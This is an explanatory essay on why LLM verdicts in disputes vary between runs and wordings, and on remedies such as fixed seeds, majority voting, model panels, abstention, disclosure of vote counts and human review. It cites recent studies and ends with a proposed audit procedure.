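Making a model consistent can increase its error. Suppose the law favours a florist in a dispute with a wholesaler, but a model finds for the wholesaler in 14 of 20 runs. If the developer makes the model return its most common verdict every time, the variation disappears, but the error rate rises from 70% to 100%. Repeating the question would also no longer reveal that the verdict was doubtful. Consistency is an improvement only if the model's usual verdict is right, and in many dilemmas nobody knows whether it is.

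*Inconsistency on Multimember Courts* argues that making individual judges more consistent could make their court less consistent. In that paper, consistency means that a judge's preferences fit together, so a judge who prefers option A to B, and B to C, should also prefer A to C.

For example, three models might vote on whether the florist should pay the full price, half the price or nothing, comparing two options at a time. Model C's preferences are circular at first, since it prefers half to full, full to nothing, and nothing to half.

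| | Full or half? | Half or nothing? | Full or nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Full | Half | Full |
| Model B | Half | Half | Nothing |
| Model C, inconsistent | Half | Nothing | Full |
| **Majority** | Half | Half | Full |
| Model C, made consistent | Full | Nothing | Nothing |
| **Majority after the change** | Full | Half | Nothing |

With the inconsistent Model C, the panel prefers paying half the price to both alternatives. After the change, Model C ranks paying nothing first, paying in full second and paying half last, so each model's preferences are consistent. But the panel now prefers full to half, half to nothing, and nothing to full. If it votes on two options and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins, so the amount the florist pays would depend on which option the panel considered last.

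## Ways to reduce the variation or disclose it

Without retraining a model to be consistent, users can hold its random sampling fixed, take a vote across several runs, decline to act when the runs disagree, or publish how they split. They can also change the question or have a person check the answer. Each remedy deals with only part of the variation, and some hide that a verdict was in doubt.

### Fixing the draw

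The easiest remedy is to set a seed or temperature 0 on a server whose arithmetic doesn't depend on batch size. The same prompt then always returns the same verdict, so a litigant can rerun it and confirm that the verdict came from the model.

Even with a fixed seed, the verdict still depends on a random draw. Suppose a model finds for the wholesaler in 14 of 20 runs of the florist's dispute and for the florist in the other 6. One seed will produce a verdict for the wholesaler every time and another a verdict for the florist, and nothing in the order form or the phone call is a reason to prefer either seed. Whoever chooses the seed can therefore try several and keep one that gives the verdict they want. If each seed has a 30% chance of favouring the florist, someone who tries five has an 83% chance of finding at least one that does. Announcing the seed in advance would prevent this, but the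 verdict would still depend on chance.

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) tested whether turning sampling off makes verdicts worse. Three open models judged whether summaries were factually consistent with the texts they summarised. The table shows how well the models matched human labels, measured as the average of their accuracy on consistent summaries and their accuracy on inconsistent ones.

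| Model | One run, sampling on (standard deviation) | Majority of three runs | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% (2.06) | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 69.8% (0.50) | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% (0.32) | 80.6% | 79.2% |

In one study, turning sampling off lowered performance by only 0.2 to 0.7 points, no more than the usual difference between one run and the next. This is weak evidence for the study's conclusion that turning sampling off hurts performance. The gains from a majority vote, 1.2 to 2.5 points, are more convincing.

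### What a majority vote changes

If each run finds for the wholesaler with probability $p$, the wholesaler wins a majority of $n$ runs, where $n$ is odd, with probability

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

| Wholesaler's chance in one run | Majority of 5 | Majority of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 56% | 61% | 68% |
| 70% | 84% | 95% |
| 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |

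If a model gives one of two possible verdicts 70% of the time, two people who each ask once will get opposite verdicts 42% of the time. If each person instead asks five times and takes the majority verdict, that falls to 27%. When the model is split 50-50, taking the majority doesn't reduce disagreement, so the method helps least in the closest cases, where verdicts vary most.

Voting also makes the model's usual verdict more likely to be returned, whether or not it is right. Suppose half of a court's disputes are easy, with an 80% chance of a correct verdict in each run, and half are hard, with a 40% chance. Overall accuracy is 60% with one run, 63% with five votes and 60% with fifteen, and it falls towards 50% as more votes are added. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cites earlier work that found this rise and fall in practice and attributed it to a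 mixture of easy and hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting lowered small models' accuracy on most of the hard science problems in one benchmark. Neither of its two warning signs that require little computation, the level of agreement and the model's uncertainty about each word, identified those problems in advance.

Voting made little difference on legal documents. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* reports that taking the majority of three answers changed the accuracy of Gemini 3.5 Flash and Jev 1.13 by about 1 point at most, sometimes up and sometimes down. Gemini had given the same answer all twelve times to each repeated prompt, so voting could not change its answers.

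### Voting across wordings

A majority vote among runs of one prompt can't remove the effect of its wording. Taking the vote over many runs of each of the three earlier versions of the florist's case changes the wholesaler's rates from 90%, 60% and 30% to 100%, 100% and 0%. As in the temperature 0 example, the sampling variance disappears and the wording variance rises from 0.06 to 0.22. Two people who use the same wording then always get the same verdict, but two who each pick a wording at random still get opposite verdicts 44% of the time, compared with 48% when each asks only once.

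Spreading a fixed number of runs across all the wordings reduces disagreement more than using them all on one. Suppose two people each run the model 15 times. If each picks one wording at random and uses it for all 15 runs, their verdicts differ 47% of the time. If each runs all three wordings five times and pools the votes, the wholesaler wins 82% of the time and their verdicts differ 29% of the time. This works only if they use the same list of wordings, and someone has to choose that list.

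Jingyuan Liu's *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) tested majority voting across wordings on a simpler task, sorting questions by the type of answer they call for. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 55% to 81% across 20 wordings of the instructions, all run at temperature 0. Two wordings gave the same label 71% of the time on average, while the majority votes of two groups of ten wordings agreed about 95% of the time. The 95% figure may be too high because groups of ten drawn from only 20 wordings can overlap. On a fact-checking task, the model's average score barely changed with the wording, but only about 30% of its exact labels were right. Liu warns that voting would reinforce such errors.

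*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of combining the scores that models gave under five wordings of a prompt. The models ran at almost zero temperature and were very consistent when the prompt stayed the same, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.89. Across wordings, agreement fell to 0.24 by the paper's summary figure, or 0.40 on average in its main table. The average of the five scores matched human ratings better than the default wording's score did in all three collections of text tested. The most common score matched them better in one collection and worse in the other two.

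The best method Subasic and colleagues tested accepted a score only if more than half of the wordings produced it, and dropped the item otherwise. Much of its advantage probably came from dropping hard items. When they kept those items and gave them the average score, the method did worse than plain averaging in two of the three collections. They also did not compare five wordings with five runs of one wording, so some of the benefit may come from repetition alone.

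To avoid running all five wordings every time, Subasic and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict when the first wording's verdict would match the majority, and ran the others only when it might not. They estimate that this cut the average number of calls from five to two and recovered 86% of the decisions that a full vote would have given.

### Panels of different models

A panel of models can outvote one model's unusual verdict. The three models Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested were mostly unstable on different appeals, so a panel of them would usually have included at least one stable model. But models also share errors, and a vote can't correct an error that most of the panel makes.

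Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. If $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two models' errors, a panel of $k$ models is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, and on two similar tests the best member beat the panel. A user wouldn't know in advance which member is best, so a panel still offers some protection against a poor choice of model. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

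*LLMs as a Jury* (Ning Liu, 2026) found that a panel of different models can do much better than one model asked repeatedly. On 30 competition mathematics problems, the answer that four different models agreed on was right 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for a majority vote among twelve answers from one model. On graduate-level science questions, the panel's gain was under 3 points and could have been due to chance.

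The number of possible wrong answers helps explain the difference. A wrong answer in mathematics can be almost any number, so mistaken models rarely agree. In Liu's formula, the chance that all $M$ models agree on the same wrong answer is the chance that all are wrong times $s^M$, where $s$ is the chance that a mistaken model gives the most common wrong answer. If $s$ is 0.5, four models that are all wrong agree only one time in sixteen. A dispute between two parties has only one wrong verdict, so $s$ is 1 and all the mistaken models agree. Panels are therefore likely to help less with verdicts than with mathematics.

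### Declining to decide

A court or company could accept a verdict only when nearly all runs agree and pass the other cases to a person. If it required nine of ten runs to agree, a dispute that splits 95 to 5 in the long run would get a verdict 91% of the time, one that splits 70 to 30 would get one 15% of the time, and one that splits evenly would get one 2% of the time. The drawback is that people would have to decide the remaining cases.

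In Kohli's data, all nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of them, compared with 63.1% of the rest. Acting only on unanimous verdicts would have raised accuracy from 72% to 91% but left the other 681 items undecided. The 9% of unanimous verdicts that were wrong would have looked certain. If the models' errors had been independent, unanimous verdicts would almost never have been wrong.

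Another option is to let the model answer that it can't decide, but *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found that model judges under-used verdicts such as "conflicting" even when their instructions allowed them. The paper also points out that a judge may have reason not to pick a side either because it is unsure which side is right or because the evidence supports both. A rule based on confidence catches only the first case, since a model can be confident about one side of a dispute that the evidence leaves open.

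*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) offers a way to test this on legal material. Each of its 5,314 questions gives an excerpt from a US court opinion and asks which of several statements describes a ruling cited in the excerpt. In one version, the researchers replaced the right statement in 1,670 of the questions and added the option "none of these". A model that still picks one of the statements in those questions has committed to an answer without any authority for it.

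### Showing the split

Reporting how often each verdict occurred shows the person affected that another run could have gone the other way, although it doesn't change any verdicts. A count such as "14 of 20 runs" is better than "70%" because it includes the number of runs. With only 20 runs, that result is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 48% to 85%. The notice should also state that the count is not the probability that the wholesaler is legally right.

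Publishing only an average over many cases would hide the close ones, so a developer should report results separately for clear and disputed cases. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) sorted the items in three collections by how much human raters agreed. Depending on the collection and criterion, 29% to 60% of items had only partial consensus and 3% to 50% had little. The developer should also publish both raw and chance-corrected agreement, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) recommends after finding cases where raw agreement was high but chance-corrected agreement was near zero.

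### Narrower rules and smaller questions

Some verdicts vary because the rule is vague. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite five rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Another model then applied each version to 5,000 real conversations, using twelve methods of interpretation borrowed from law, such as reading a rule narrowly or by its purpose. The researchers measured disagreement between the methods as entropy, which is 0 when all twelve agree.

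| Original rule: a response must... | Revised rule: a response must... | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| minimize overall threats to humanity | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |

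A reply with a cake recipe doesn't oppose torture, so a literal reader would find that it violates the original rule, but a reader who considered the rule's purpose would not. The first revision worked because both readers would find no violation of the revised rule.

But the revised rule is also weaker, because it allows a reply that discusses torture neutrally, which the original did not. Most of the seven people who compared the selected rules saw no substantial change in meaning, but a developer who wanted the model to actively oppose torture would no longer have a rule requiring it. He and colleagues acknowledge that a more consistent rule may not match what its author intended. They also kept the original wording of five other rules and told a panel of models which method of interpretation to use. This generally reduced disagreement too, although some methods worked for only some rules.

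Splitting a question into smaller ones can help in a similar way. In the florist's case, a court could ask whether 3 June counts as "around 1 June", whether the wholesaler knew the date of the wedding, and whether a remark on the phone can change a written term, instead of asking who wins. The first two answers may be steady, which would show that the verdict depends on the third. *SLR-Eval* (2026) used small yes-or-no criteria to grade software designs, and nine model judgments were unanimous on 86% of nearly 40,000 decisions. The study did not grade the same designs with one broad question, so it can't show how much the splitting helped. Small questions can also be unclear. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026), agreement between models and a human reader ranged from about 10% to nearly 100% depending on the question, and the researchers used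 the worst results to decide which questions to rewrite.

### Whether human review absorbs the variation

Many organisations rely on a person to make the final decision. If that person would decide the same way whatever the model returned, the model's variation would do no harm. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, using 19,545 real applications to a selective US university in the 2022 admissions cycle.

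Researchers built two models to predict admission, using the same method and slightly different past data. The models were about equally accurate, but they gave 73% of applicants different scores on a scale from 1 to 10. For each applicant, admissions officers saw the score from one model, picked at random, and didn't know which model it was.

Among the 14,305 applicants whose scores differed, showing the higher score raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points (95% confidence interval about −0.2 to 1.1). Larger gaps between the scores did not produce consistently larger effects. Lee and colleagues conclude that the score officers saw largely did not affect their decisions.

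That conclusion is reasonable for large effects, but only about 4% of these applicants were admitted when officers saw the lower score. The data can't quite rule out an increase of 1.1 percentage points, which would improve an applicant's chance by roughly a quarter.

It is also unclear whether the scores had so little effect because officers ignored them or because officers used them but discounted small differences. If officers ignored the scores, human review removed the variation by removing the model's influence, and the university gained little from the model. The setting also favoured independent judgment, because officers had essays and recommendation letters, and no score automatically admitted or rejected anyone. A language model's verdict usually comes with a written argument for one side, which may be harder to set aside than a number.

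Other field studies that Lee and colleagues review give mixed results. Child welfare workers were less likely to follow a risk tool when the score on their screen was wrong. In Virginia, however, judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher risk scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores, although they used the scores less over time. In another experiment, people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate. So an organisation can't assume that its reviewers' decisions will stay the same when the model's verdict changes. It can ask reviewers to record a decision before they see the verdict, or show different reviewers opposite verdicts on the same old case and compare their decisions.

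### An audit procedure

An organisation could check a model as follows before using it to decide disputes. No standard sets these numbers, and a decision with serious consequences would justify stricter ones.

1. **Cases.** Draw 200 past cases at random from the real caseload. Kohli's estimate of how far models' errors overlap settled down at about that number. Add some cases that divided experienced people and some that lack the information needed for a decision.
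2. **Wordings.** Have several people write five versions of the question before anyone sees a result. Vary the order of the parties and the labels, and ask someone else to confirm that all five ask the same thing.
3. **Runs.** Run each version ten times, spread over at least two days, with the settings that the organisation will use in practice. That makes 10,000 calls for the 200 random cases. At the prices in *Same Scores, Different Decisions* for OpenAI's Terra model, these would cost about $30 to $70 for short contract questions, and more for long case files.
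4. **Measures.** Calculate how often two runs disagree when the wording stays the same and when it changes. Compare the usual verdicts with careful human decisions as well, because a model that is always wrong will pass any test of consistency.
5. **Thresholds.** Set the limits before testing. For example, reject the model if two runs with randomly chosen wordings disagree on more than 5% of ordinary cases. In daily use, run each wording twice and accept a verdict only if nine of the ten runs agree. A single wording that reliably reverses the verdict then produces two dissents, enough to send the case to a person. Have people review a random sample of the unanimous verdicts too.
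6. **Publication.** Publish the prompts, model version, settings, dates and thresholds, with the count of verdicts for each case as far as privacy allows. Include refusals, unreadable answers and the share of cases sent to people. Give each person affected the count for their own case, and repeat the audit whenever the provider changes the model.
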